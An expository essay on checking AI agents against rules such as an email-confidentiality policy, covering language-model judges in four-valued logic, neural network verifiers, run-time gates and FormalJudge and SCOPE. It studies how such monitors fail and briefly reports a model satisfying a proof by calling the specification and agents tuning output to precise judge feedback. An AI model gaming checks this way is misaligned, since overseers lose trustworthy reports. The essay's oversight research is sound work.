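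Combining two doubtful verdicts can also produce a definite one. Suppose the company narrows its rule to messages that are confidential and damaging, and the judge returns "both" for confidential and "neither" for damaging. The combination is ⟨t ∧ f, t ∨ f⟩, or ⟨f, t⟩, which is "false", so even the cautious gate would send the message. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof that the conjunction of "both" and "neither" is "false", and describes this as resolving the conflict pessimistically. In a prohibition, however, the result is permissive, because "false" means that the ban does not apply.

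### Fixing each verdict

A language model may answer the same question differently on different days. Taking the majority of three answers makes this rarer but does not prevent it. A proof may use the same atom on several lines, and the atom must have the same truth value on all of them. As with the archiving rule, nothing follows from two lines if message 14 is confidential on one and not on the other.

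Allen and colleagues therefore add a cache, a permanent store of verdicts. When the program needs the value of an atom, it checks the cache first. If the atom is there, the program uses the stored pair. Otherwise it queries the model and stores the answer, which remains the atom's value from then on.

The cache keeps the judge consistent about each formula, but two formulas that express the same fact can still get different verdicts. Suppose the agent sends the same text to two suppliers, as message 14 and message 22. The formulas confidential(14) and confidential(22) are different, so the program queries the model twice and may block one copy and send the other. Verdicts can also conflict if one part of the specification uses "confidential" and another uses "clientSecret" for the same idea. Storing verdicts by the text of the message would give exact copies the same verdict, but a paraphrase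 would still be judged separately.

An author can connect two formulas with an extra rule, such as "every client secret is confidential". The program would then detect any verdicts from the model that violated the rule. But the author has to think of each connection in advance, and there are endless ways to reword an email.

A permanent verdict can also go out of date. The client's profit figure will stop being confidential when the results are published next week, but the cache would still hold the old verdict. The atom could include the date, so that each day gets its own verdict. Allen and colleagues' software can also delete a stored verdict and ask the model again, although any conclusion that relied on the old one then needs a new proof.

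### What the theorems establish

The "sound and complete" of the paper's title are standard terms in logic. A proof system is sound if everything it proves from some premises really follows from them. It is complete if it can prove everything that follows. AC already had a proof system with both properties, which Ferguson (2021) set out in *Tableaux and Restricted Quantification for Systems Related to Weak Kleene Logic*. Allen and colleagues prove that it keeps both when a language model supplies the interpretation. If Γ is a finite set of premises and φ a conclusion, then

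Γ ⊢ φ if and only if Γ ⊨ φ

where Γ ⊢ φ means that the system can prove φ from Γ, and Γ ⊨ φ means that φ follows from Γ under all interpretations of the kind a cached model can supply. Soundness is the direction from left to right, and completeness is the other.

In AC, an interpretation is anything that gives each atom one pair of values. A model with a cache does this, so every interpretation it supplies is an ordinary one, and whatever holds under all ordinary interpretations also holds under the model's. This gives soundness. For completeness, the values of any ordinary interpretation can be copied into the cache before the program starts. The program then finds every answer in the cache and never calls the model, so a cached model could also supply that interpretation. The two classes of interpretations are therefore the same, and Ferguson's theorems apply unchanged.

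The second half of that argument uses a cache that no language model has filled, so we can test it by replacing the model with a coin. We toss the coin twice for each new atom, once for "verified" and once for "refuted", and store the results. Every atom now has one fixed pair of values, so the coin supplies an interpretation and both theorems still hold. About a quarter of the time, the tosses will label a client's bank details "not confidential", and the program will correctly derive from this that the agent may email them to a stranger.

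So the theorems justify the inference but not the verdicts. Allen and colleagues write that the results concern how the reasoner treats the values of atoms and not how good those values are. Besides stable verdicts, they assume that the wording given to the model faithfully expresses the formula, but the proof never uses this second assumption, and they note elsewhere that the theorems rely only on stability. The theorems hold whether we take a verdict as settling what "confidential" means in the rule or as fallible evidence of it.

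Protecting the inference from errors is still useful. When Yu and colleagues had a model judge whole policies, it made mistakes about dates that a program would have avoided. With a sound proof system, a wrong conclusion must come from a wrong premise or a wrong verdict, and a person can find which by reading the proof. Completeness is less useful in practice because it guarantees that a proof exists, but not that the program will find it quickly.

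The theorems also cover only conclusions that hold under every interpretation, such as "if all approved messages go into the archive, and message 14 is approved, then message 14 goes into the archive". They don't cover "message 14 breaks the rule", which depends on a particular verdict. To reach such conclusions, the team's program has a rule, absent from Ferguson's system, that queries the model about an atom and adds the answer to the proof. The verdict then serves as an additional premise for anything derived from it.

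Finally, the theorems are about a proof system on paper, and a program that implements it can have bugs. The team ran 311 tests on their program, but its download page, *wKrQ*, still warns that it is research software that may contain errors.

### Tests on factual questions

Allen and colleagues tested how good the verdicts are, using 400 items from each of two collections. GPQA has difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and SimpleQA has short questions on general knowledge. Each item was a question with a proposed answer, and half of the answers were right. The judges were three large models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick) and three smaller ones. For comparison, the team also asked each model a single question, whether the answer was true or false.

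They counted "both" and "neither" as abstentions and scored the other verdicts by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the labels "right" and "wrong". A label's F1 combines how often the judge is correct when it gives that label with how many of the items that should get that label do get it. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5 on these evenly split collections.

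| Collection | Models | Macro F1, two questions | Share of items answered | Macro F1, single question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Larger | 0.699 | 59% | 0.633 |
| GPQA | Smaller | 0.608 | 50% | 0.559 |
| SimpleQA | Larger | 0.736 | 58% | 0.657 |
| SimpleQA | Smaller | 0.624 | 50% | 0.570 |

Asking two questions seems to help, but the two scores cover different sets of items. The single-question judges answered nearly every item, while the two-question judges skipped four or five in ten. If the skipped items were the hard ones, the score would rise even if the second question improved no verdicts. For example, a judge might be right on 74% of the items it would choose to answer and 57% of the others. If it would choose to answer 59% of the items, its accuracy would be 74% when it may skip items and 67% when it may not. These numbers are invented, and they are accuracies rather than F1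 scores, but the seven-point gap is close to the real gaps for the larger models. A fairer test would score the single-question judges only on the items that the two-question judges answered.

Adding the second question also used about twice as many tokens and took between two and a half and three times as long.

The larger models returned "both" on about 30% of items and "neither" on about 11%. If the email judge did the same, a cautious gate would refer about 120 of the 300 unapproved messages in the earlier example to a person. Allen and colleagues argue that "both" reveals a contradiction in what the model has learned that rewording the statement cannot remove. I doubt this explains most of the "both" verdicts, because their rate depends heavily on the prompt.

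GPT-4o returned "both" on 8% of the GPQA items with short prompts and on 50% with longer prompts that told it to reason step by step. The longer refutation prompt tells the model to focus on "building an affirmative case for why the answer is incorrect", and a capable model can build such a case against many true statements.

The verdicts also depend on the choice of model. With the step-by-step prompts on SimpleQA, the two GPT models returned "both" on 59% of items and almost never returned "neither", while the two Claude models returned "both" on about 20% and "neither" on about 30%. A gate that sends a message unless the rule is refuted will send it on "neither" and block it on "both". Replacing one model with another could therefore change what the company sends, even if the models had the same factual knowledge.

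These figures are a weak guide to how well a model would judge "confidential" today. The team ran the experiments in the first half of 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced all six. More importantly, there may be no correct label to score the judge against for "a decent quarter, I hear", whereas examiners can look up the answer to a chemistry question.

### A knowledge base with planted errors

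Allen and colleagues also tested the whole system on a small collection of 28 general rules about medicines and 200 facts about particular drugs. They deliberately made some of the rules false, including one stating that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, are not addictive.

The program applied the rules to the facts and derived 712 new statements. For instance, it derived that Valium is not addictive from the false rule and the fact that Valium is a benzodiazepine. It then asked GPT-4o to verify and refute each derived statement. GPT-4o could not verify the Valium statement but could refute it, so the program recorded a conflict and continued. It found 92 conflicts, including one for each of the 25 opioids that the rules implied were not addictive, and none of them affected the other conclusions.

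These conflicts arose between a definite answer from the model and the rules, unlike the "both" that a judge can return by itself. The program cannot determine which side is right. If the rule had been correct and the model mistaken, the program would have recorded the same kind of conflict, and a pharmacist would have to settle it either way.

The example is deliberately artificial, as the team says, and the planted errors concern well-known drugs. It doesn't measure how often the system would miss a subtle error or object to a correct rule. The result for aspirin is closer to the problem of vague terms. The rules implied that aspirin is safe for the heart, and the model returned "neither". Low doses protect some patients but put others at risk of bleeding, so the answer depends on which patients "safe" is meant to cover.

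The system also has no defence against a confident mistake. If the model wrongly refutes confidential(14), and nothing else in the specification bears on that verdict, the system records no contradiction and the agent sends the message. Allen and colleagues accept that a wrong definite verdict does as much harm as any other false statement in a knowledge base.

Deriving the 712 statements by logic took 0.006 seconds, while checking them took 4,272 calls to the model and nearly eight minutes.

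### Probabilities instead of verdicts

An older approach lets the network give a probability. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, extended a probabilistic version of Prolog, the language of the 1986 citizenship program, with neural predicates. A neural predicate is an atom whose probability comes from a neural network. *Declarative Design of Neural Predicates in Neuro-Symbolic Systems* (2024) summarises how the program calculates with these probabilities. It considers every possible world, meaning every way of making the uncertain facts true or false, and multiplies the probabilities of the facts to get the probability of that world. The probability of a conclusion q is the sum over the worlds where it holds:

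P(q) = Σ P(w), summed over the worlds w in which q is true

Suppose the agent sends messages 14 and 15 without approval, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 of being confidential. The agent has broken the rule in three of the four possible worlds. Both messages are confidential with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, only message 14 is with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and only message 15 is with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The probability of a breach is the sum of these, 0.76.

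This gives the company a figure it can compare with a limit, unlike the four outcomes. DeepProbLog can also train the network on examples of correct conclusions, so a record of which batches of emails broke the rule could help teach it what "confidential" means. Allen and colleagues object that ordinary probability cannot represent the contradictions that language models produce. The probabilities of "confidential" and "not confidential" must add up to 1, so a probability of 0.5 could mean that the network has strong evidence on both sides or none.

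A network that gives every message a probability of 0.5, the counterpart of the coin, would produce calculations just as exact as a good network's. The multiplication also treats the two messages as independent. If both quote the same client file, they are probably either both confidential or both not, and the true probability of a breach could be closer to 0.7 than to 0.76.

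## Checking one case and proving all cases

Once the judge has given a verdict on message 14, a program can work out whether sending that message breaks the rule. This is a run-time check, which tests the specification on one actual case or one recorded run. Before switching the agent on, the company may also want assurance that the agent will obey the rule for any message it could write. That requires a universal proof, which shows that the specification holds for every input or behaviour in a stated set.

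### Why the proof needs the judge's formula

Suppose a second neural network, A, decides what happens to each outgoing message that has no approval. It returns "send" or "hold", and a held message waits for a manager. With J(m) again as the judge's answer on confidentiality, the company wants to prove:

for every message m: if J(m) = yes, then A(m) = hold

To check message 14 alone, a program runs both networks on it and compares their answers. The check uses only those answers, so J could be a commercial model on another company's servers.

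Testing cannot cover every message. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of 20 tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A proof must cover all of them at once, which requires a mathematical description of J. For example, we can prove from the formula that x² + 1 is never negative, without trying every number. If we had only a sealed machine that returned x² + 1, a million tests could not rule out a negative result on the next one.

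A neural network's formula consists of its structure and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. If the developer keeps the weights secret, the company cannot write down the formula. J also has to be a fixed function, but a language model's answers can vary, and the cache that Allen and colleagues use fixes a verdict only after the program has requested it.

### Neural networks inside a specification

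Early verifiers for neural networks mostly handled properties that people can state as simple constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, such as adversarial robustness, which means that small changes to an input do not change the output. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to cover properties such as "the car slows down whenever a stop sign appears in front of it". Stating this in pixels would take a formula covering every position, shape and angle of a stop sign. Anyone who had that formula, they point out, could use it to program a stop-sign detector without machine learning.

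They therefore train a separate network, g, to detect stop signs, and write it into the property as a specification network. If f is the network that drives the car and x is a camera image, the property becomes:

if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

Xie and colleagues write such properties in a language they call NESAL, for Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language. Each property has a condition on the inputs, a list of networks to run, and a condition on the results:

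{x₁ = x₂}  y₁ ← f(x₁) ∧ y₂ ← g(x₂)  {y₂ = yes → y₁ = decelerate}

The first part requires both networks to receive the same image. The middle part stores their outputs as y₁ and y₂, and the verifier has to prove the last part.

To reason about the networks, the verifier turns every neuron into a constraint. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For a neuron with inputs X₁ to Xₙ and output X, the constraint is:

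(Y = w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ + b) ∧ (Y ≤ 0 → X = 0) ∧ (Y > 0 → X = Y)

Here the w's are the weights, b is another learned number, and Y is the sum. Joining the constraints for all the neurons in f gives a formula φ_f that describes the whole network, and g gets a formula φ_g in the same way. If *pre* and *post* are the conditions on the inputs and the results, the property holds when this formula is true for all values of its variables:

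ψ = (pre ∧ φ_f ∧ φ_g) → post

A program called a constraint solver then looks for values that make ψ false, meaning values that satisfy *pre*, φ_f and φ_g but not *post*. Any such values include an image on which the car breaks the rule. If no such values exist, the property holds for every image.

Theorem 1, which justifies this step, has a misprint. In the printed version, f satisfies the property if and only if ¬ψ is "satisfiable". The word should be "unsatisfiable", because a solution of ¬ψ is a counterexample, and the theorem's next sentence treats it as one.

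### An example with two neurons

The email rule can show the method on a very small scale. Let x, a number from 0 to 1, be the share of a message's phrases that also occur in a client file. The judge has one neuron, u = max(0, x − 0.4), and classifies the message as confidential if u > 0.2. The network that handles unapproved messages also has one neuron, v = max(0, 2x − 1), and holds the message if v ≥ 0.4. The property is:

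{0 ≤ x ≤ 1}  u ← g(x) ∧ v ← f(x)  {u > 0.2 → v ≥ 0.4}

The solver looks for an x with u > 0.2 and v < 0.4:

- u can exceed 0.2 only if x − 0.4 > 0.2, so x > 0.6.
- For such an x, 2x − 1 is positive, so v = 2x − 1. Then v < 0.4 means x < 0.7.

Any x between 0.6 and 0.7 is a counterexample. At x = 0.65, u is 0.25 and v is 0.3, so the agent sends a message that the judge classifies as confidential.

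The company could repair the agent by making it hold messages from v ≥ 0.2. The solver would then have to find an x that is both above and below 0.6. No such x exists, so the property holds for all the infinitely many values between 0 and 1.

Raising the judge's threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 would also give a valid proof, since no x is both above and below 0.7, but the agent would still send the message at 0.65. The solver cannot determine which repair is right, because the counterexample shows only that the two networks disagree. Somebody has to read the message and decide whether it is confidential.

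In the car example, if g detects a stop sign and f does not brake, f may have missed a sign, or g may have misclassified a red balloon as one. If both networks miss a sign covered in snow, they agree, so the solver finds nothing wrong. To avoid shared errors, Xie and colleagues advise training the two networks on different data, preferably with different structures. They also suggest that regulators could supply specification networks.

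### What the first experiments proved

Xie and colleagues built their method into an existing verifier, Marabou, and tried it on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. They tested three properties:

1. If the specification network detects a given digit or sign, the main network gives the same answer.
2. If an image resembles the training data and the main network assigns it to a given class, it does so with high confidence.
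3. Two networks with possibly different structures give nearly the same outputs.

The networks were tiny, with 10 to 105 hidden neurons (those between input and output). To keep the proofs manageable, the team shrank the traffic signs to 16 by 16 pixels and, for the second property, the digits to 14 by 14. With five repetitions, ten classes per collection and several settings, there were 2,200 tasks.

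The verifier proved the first property in all 50 tasks that tested it on traffic-sign networks. One digit task timed out, and all the other tasks ended in counterexamples. Xie and colleagues note that they had not trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties, and they think the low resolution explains the 50 proofs.

The first property may instead hold because the specification network never detects the sign, which would make the property's "if" part always false. This is a concern because the property covers every possible input, including random noise, on which two separately trained networks have little reason to agree. Anyone using such a proof should check that the specification network detects some real signs.

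Noise also makes counterexamples less useful. When the team dropped the requirement that images resemble the training data, the counterexamples for digits looked like random dots and much less like digits. The team tested resemblance with a specification network trained to reproduce normal images. An image counted as unusual if the network reproduced it badly. An email company could use the same method to exclude gibberish, but "looks like an ordinary email" would then be a second judged predicate.

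### Judging first and proving afterwards

A verifier doesn't need a formula for the judge if the judge runs only before the proof starts. *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for requests such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded". A language model extracts the object, "bird beak", and the operation, "occlude". A second model, which can look for any object a user describes, draws a box around the beak in one photograph. If the user approves the box, a program writes an ordinary robustness property about the pixels inside it. A standard verifier then checks whether any permitted change to those pixels alters the classification.

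The box is four fixed numbers by the time the verifier runs, so the size of the model that drew it makes no difference. But the proof covers only variations of one photograph, so each new photograph needs a new box and a new proof.

Language models extracted the objects and operations correctly in 85% to 100% of cases. Locating the object in the image was much harder. The best of the four settings was right for 55% of the bird images and the worst for 23%. At least one setting was right for 83%, but a user would have to recognise which one. Elboher and colleagues say that their framework preserves the soundness of the verifier, and this is true for the property the verifier receives. But if the box is wrongly drawn around a wing, the verifier proves something about the wing. A user therefore has to check the box for every image.

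### How large a network can verifiers handle?

Verifiers have improved greatly since 2022. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen tools on the same problems. The contest's new file format allows one specification to include several networks, a feature Xie and colleagues had to add to Marabou themselves. The table gives results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, on four sets of problems. Parameters are the numbers a network learns.

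| Problem set | Networks | Parameters | What one proof covers | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | An image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels of a single image | 18 of 18 proved |
| ViT | Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to all pixels of a single image | 123 of 200 proved |
| safeNLP | Sentence classifiers | About 4,000 | A region around one sentence and its rewordings | 418 proved, 662 refuted |
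| cersyve | Safety checks for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | All states of a system that two to six numbers describe | 6 proved, 6 refuted |

The proofs behind the figure of 138 million cover only small changes to one image, which makes the figure less impressive. The cersyve proofs cover a system's whole range of states, which is the kind of coverage the email company would want for messages, but the networks have at most six inputs.

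Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are harder to verify than simpler image classifiers. The ViT problems use deliberately shallow and narrow networks. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the judges that Allen and colleagues tested, has about 400 billion parameters, nearly 3,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and about five million times as many as the larger ViT network.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to a real language model by using the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The method checks whether the model's next token stays the same within a tiny neighbourhood of an input. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 40% of the samples. It certified 54% with a smaller safety multiplier, but some of those certificates were wrong. With the larger multiplier, there were no errors in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model. These results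 are good evidence for the method, but choosing a multiplier because it passed tests gives a weaker guarantee than a proof.

Larger networks are harder to verify because each ReLU neuron can be active or inactive, so the number of possible combinations doubles with each added neuron. The 60 hidden neurons in one of Xie and colleagues' digit tasks allow about 10¹⁸ combinations. Good tools rule out most of these without trying them, but *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance quickly as networks grow. Tools for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete, which means they may fail to prove a true property.

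The two-neuron example shows how this happens. Many tools calculate a range for each neuron instead of its exact value. For x between 0 and 1, u lies between 0 and 0.6, and v lies between 0 and 1. A tool that uses only these ranges cannot rule out u = 0.6 with v = 0, which no x produces, so it cannot prove that the repaired agent obeys the rule. If the tool splits the range of x at 0.6, the proof succeeds. When x is below 0.6, u is at most 0.2, so the judge never returns "confidential", and when x is above 0.6, v is at least 0.2, so the agent holds every message. Large networks may need an enormous number of splits.

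Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard tools have to fit all their matrices on a single graphics processor. The paper uses methods from the training of large models to spread the work over several processors. This helps with memory but does not reduce the number of splits.

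The verifiers are also programs, and they have bugs. One tool in the contest, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 ViT problems, 77 more than the winner. The contest accepts a reported proof unless another tool finds a counterexample, and the designers had already removed most of the problems that had counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

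### Three ways around the size limit

A company that wants a large language model to judge "confidential" could settle for run-time checks. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) describes a run-time monitor for an experimental NASA rover, which must reach a traffic cone once it is on a path. For each camera image, the model CLIP scores how well the image matches a caption for "on path" and one for "cone encounter". A score above 0.4 makes the corresponding atom, a basic true-or-false statement, true. A small program derived from a temporal-logic formula then tracks the atoms' truth values from image to image.

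The monitor can check a trip without anyone analysing CLIP, but it gives no assurance about the next trip. It also suits some rules better than others. A rover that has not reached the cone may still get there, so the monitor cannot establish from an unfinished run that the rover has broken the requirement. An agent breaks the email rule at the moment it sends a message, so a program that checks each message just before then can prevent the breach.

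That suggests a second option, which is to prove something about the checking program and leave the judge out of the proof. Suppose every outgoing message has to pass through this gate:

1. If a manager has approved the message, send it.
2. Otherwise, query the judge. If the verdict is "not confidential", send the message.
3. In all other cases, including an abstention or a failed call, hold the message.

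A message can leave only through step 1, where it has approval, or step 2, where the judge has returned "not confidential". So for every possible judge J, the system satisfies G((send(m) ∧ J(m)) → approved(m)). The proof is a few lines long and doesn't use the model's weights, so the company can replace the model without redoing the proof.

The proof holds only if the agent has no other route to the mail server and cannot change the message between the verdict and the sending. Each message must also have a single stored verdict. Engineers know how to establish these conditions for ordinary software.

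The proof covers every judge, including bad ones that always return "not confidential" or block everything, so it doesn't guarantee that any email goes out. The company can get a slightly stronger guarantee by adding rules that override the judge. For example, if the gate always holds unapproved messages with attachments from the client folder, no such attachment leaves without approval, whatever the judge returns.

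The third option is a judge small enough to analyse, such as the sentence classifiers in the safeNLP problems. One set of problems is about people asking a chatbot whether it is human, and the other is about medical questions. The designers generated rewordings of each sentence, used a language model, Sentence-BERT, to turn every version into a list of numbers, and reduced each list to 30 numbers. They took the smallest box in this 30-dimensional space that contains all versions of the sentence. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

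Such a proof covers infinitely many points, including untested rewordings that fall inside the box. But it doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which may place a new paraphrase outside the box or a sentence with a different meaning inside it. The classifier can be small only because a much larger network processes the text first. Anthropic's linear probe has the same limitation, because its one-line formula takes its inputs from inside a large language model.

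### What cheaper proofs would change

AI has made proofs much easier to produce. AI systems can now prove major theorems and write the proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step. Anyone who trusts Lean and agrees with the formal statement of the theorem doesn't have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof.

This should help most with the gate, because proving that real mail software has no second route to the server is long, tedious work that used to take specialists. AI also helps build verifiers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck came a close second in the 2026 contest, with no incorrect answers.

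A clever prover may find a short proof about the judge itself that a general tool would miss, but some true properties of networks probably have no short proof. (Complexity theorists expect this because they doubt that NP equals coNP.) Many of the properties people want to prove are also false. Xie and colleagues' verifier found counterexamples in nearly all of its tasks, and the contest's tools refuted 61% of the safeNLP problems. A better prover would find the counterexamples sooner. The company could then retrain its judge and try again, but it is hard to believe that a large language model would judge all 10⁹⁴ texts correctly.

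The company most wants to know whether J detects every confidential message. Unlike a mathematical theorem, this claim has no formal statement, because the company brought in J to avoid defining "confidential". Even unlimited proving power would not supply one. A prover can compare J with a second network or a written definition, but people then have to decide whether that network or definition captures what they mean by "confidential".

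## Experiments with policies split into small judged questions

Even a company that cannot define "confidential" may be able to divide it into narrower questions. A model could decide whether a message m concerns a client, whether the client has published the information, and whether the recipient r already knows it. Logic would then combine the answers:

confidential(m, r) = aboutClient(m) ∧ ¬published(m) ∧ ¬knows(r, m)

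Each question is easier than the original one, and a person can see which answer led to a verdict. The last condition also lets the agent send clients their own tax files. But dividing a vague term also changes what it covers. Under this formula, the remark about the cheerful receptionist is confidential because it concerns a client, nobody has published it and the supplier doesn't know it.

### FormalJudge and the trip to Paris

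Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, use this kind of division to check recorded runs of AI agents. In their example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if the trip involves a flight, the hotel must start on arrival day. The agent books a $450 flight that leaves New York on 15 March and lands on 16 March. It also books three hotel nights for $300, starting on 15 March. FormalJudge checks the run in four steps:

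1. **Decomposition.** A language model breaks the request into "atomic facts", which correspond to atoms. Here they are whether there is a flight, the total cost, the budget, the arrival date and the check-in date.
2. **Extraction.** An ordinary parser reads whatever the records hold in a fixed format, such as prices and dates. A language model answers the remaining questions, and sees only the part of the run that each question needs.
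3. **Specification.** A language model writes the facts and the conditions in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.
4. **Solving.** Dafny passes the result to Z3, a constraint solver, which determines whether all the conditions hold.

For the Paris trip there are two conditions:

- total ≤ budget, or 750 ≤ 800, which is true
- flight → (check-in ≥ arrival), or 15 March ≥ 16 March, which is false

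Both conditions have to hold, so the verdict is "unsafe", which is correct because the hotel booking starts a day too early. But the second condition is weaker than the user's rule. "On arrival day" means the two dates are equal, while the formula would also accept a booking that starts a week after the traveller lands. Z3 could not detect that false pass, because it receives the formula and not the user's sentence.

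### What the solver proves

Zhou and colleagues say that their system produces "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic scores", but its last step is a run-time check. By then, the Dafny file sets every fact to true or false, so the solver has no unknown values left to reason about.

One case in FormalJudge resembles the email rule. A user tells an agent to share a customer list with an outside marketing agency. The agent opens the file, which contains names, email addresses and phone numbers, sends it, and only then mentions that the data is sensitive. FormalJudge records that the file contains personal data, that the agent shared it externally, and that the agent neither gave a warning beforehand nor asked for confirmation. From these facts it derives a violation. If the model had wrongly answered that the file contained no personal data, Z3 would have derived the opposite verdict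 just as rigorously, because the proof assumes that the model's answers are correct.

The rule also differs between parts of the work. In the case study, an agent that shares personal data externally commits a violation if it omits either the warning or the request for confirmation. In a later list of formulas, only missing confirmation is a violation. An agent that got confirmation without giving a warning would therefore break the first version but obey the second, and the solver would check either version without raising an error.

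Zhou and colleagues argue that Dafny offers more than Python because a formal proof can cover all possible inputs, while a Python script checks particular cases. This is true in general, but it makes little difference when the inputs are constants, because one line of Python can also establish that 750 is at most 800. A proof covering all inputs would need a formula for the model that supplies the facts, which FormalJudge does not have.

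On VitaBench, one of the benchmarks, even the combining step may not be purely logical. The set-up lists a "Dafny LLM", a "Semantic LLM" and an "Aggregator LLM", so a language model seems to have merged the results into the final verdict.

### The gain over model judges

Zhou and colleagues tested FormalJudge on runs from seven agent models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. They report an average improvement of 16.6% over judges that read the run and give a verdict directly. The individual gains in their results average 17.7 percentage points. The largest gains are on a benchmark about deception, and without it the average is 12.5 points.

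The table gives the average accuracy on the other two benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench covers harmful uses of tools, and VitaBench covers errands with many constraints, such as food deliveries and travel bookings.

| Method | Agent-SafetyBench | VitaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 59.9% | 66.2% |
| Model judge with structured input | 65.3% | 67.3% |
| Model judge that writes Python checks | 66.4% | 69.8% |
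| FormalJudge | 76.2% | 74.8% |

The judge with structured input received the run as labelled fields instead of raw text. It did slightly better than the ordinary judge, so part of the ordinary judge's difficulty was finding the facts. FormalJudge did better than both. It also beat the judge that wrote Python checks, by 9.8 points on one benchmark and 5.0 on the other.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models struggle mainly with combining facts and that formal logic solves this. Their results support the first claim better than the second. The Python judge wrote a script for the whole check instead of asking a separate question about each fact, so the comparison changes both how the check is divided and which language is used. A fairer test would give the same extracted facts to Dafny, Python and a model. The researchers describe a judge that first extracts facts and then reasons about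 them informally, but they leave it out of their main results. I expect Python and Dafny would perform about equally well if given identical facts.

They also gave the agent the verdict, the Dafny code and the conditions it had broken, and let it try again. After three rounds, Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8%. With feedback from ordinary judges, the score reached 83.5% when the judge had worked examples and 85.5% when the judge reasoned step by step. Precise feedback clearly helps an agent satisfy a check, but the agent can then read exactly which conditions it has to meet, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect a proxy to stop tracking the real concept in that situation. Another model gave the final verdict, so these scores don't establish that a person would have found the new responses safer.

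### Ground truth from other models

The accuracy figures measure agreement with a panel of three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Zhou and colleagues had each model judge every run three times and took the majority verdict as the correct answer. The panel includes the model that also served as the judge.

Their appendices describe the procedure differently. Claude Opus 4.5 alone supplied the labels for VitaBench. The labels for Agent-SafetyBench came from the benchmark's own annotations, and the panel decided only the ambiguous cases.

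Claude Opus 4.5 was used for both labelling and judging, but this does not obviously favour FormalJudge, since the ordinary judges used the same model. It is puzzling, though, that Claude as an ordinary judge agreed with Claude's own labels only 66% of the time on VitaBench. When labelling, Claude had extended time to reason and a list of ten kinds of check, including budgets, time windows and delivery range. A method that divides a request into similar checks may agree with those labels partly because it tests for the same things.

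*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses a language model to translate a written policy into formal rules. The last test checks whether the rules agree with a model that reads the original policy. The same underlying model does both jobs, so a wrong translation passes if the model misunderstands a clause the same way both times.

Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, measured how much a successful proof shows about the extraction before it. One model turned the eligibility criteria of a clinical trial into a Dafny specification, and another wrote a program that had to satisfy it. When both received the same list of extracted facts, the proof succeeded for 50 of 52 documents. When each read the text separately, the proof succeeded for only 59.3% of documents, even though GPT-4.1 mini filled both roles. In 26.4% of cases, the two readings contained incompatible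 limits.

Some of this disagreement comes from the design, because one prompt called for a literal reading and the other for the clinical intent. But the task covered only criteria containing numbers, which should be much easier to extract than a term like "confidential". A newer pair of models agreed on only 34.4% of documents. In one run with a weaker model, the program satisfied the specification by calling it, so the proof succeeded without a second reading of the text.

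### SCOPE: small models and ordinary code

Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, keep the division into small questions but do without a solver. SCOPE turns a written policy into a program with three kinds of parts:

- **predicates**, which are questions that a cheap language model answers with a label such as yes or no
- **extractors**, which are ordinary functions that count words or pick out part of a text
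- **Python code**, which chooses the text for each predicate and combines the answers

In one policy for short messages from a fitness coach, an extractor checks that a message has fewer than 18 words, while a model decides whether its tone is judgemental. Python can repeat a question for every item in a list, or ask a second question only if the first answer calls for it. SCOPE can also enforce conditions that need a judgement about meaning in each case, whereas the gate that Yu and colleagues compile in NOMOS applies its rules without calling a model.

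The search for a program starts with the whole policy as a single predicate. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, then improves the program in rounds:

1. It runs the program on labelled examples and traces each mistake to a question or to the code.
2. It rewrites that part, for instance by splitting a question in two.
3. It compares the new program with the policy and invents cases that the program will probably get wrong.
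4. Acting as a "teacher", it labels the new cases from the full policy, without seeing the labels intended for them. A case joins the examples only if the two labels match.

The search runs for at most eight rounds and returns the version that does best on the original human-labelled examples. It can find mistakes in the code as well as in the questions. For example, the coaching policy audits an automated critic and counts a rejection as faulty if the critic cites false evidence. One early program confirmed that a rejected message had too many sentences but never checked the critic's evidence, which cited semicolons that were not in the message.

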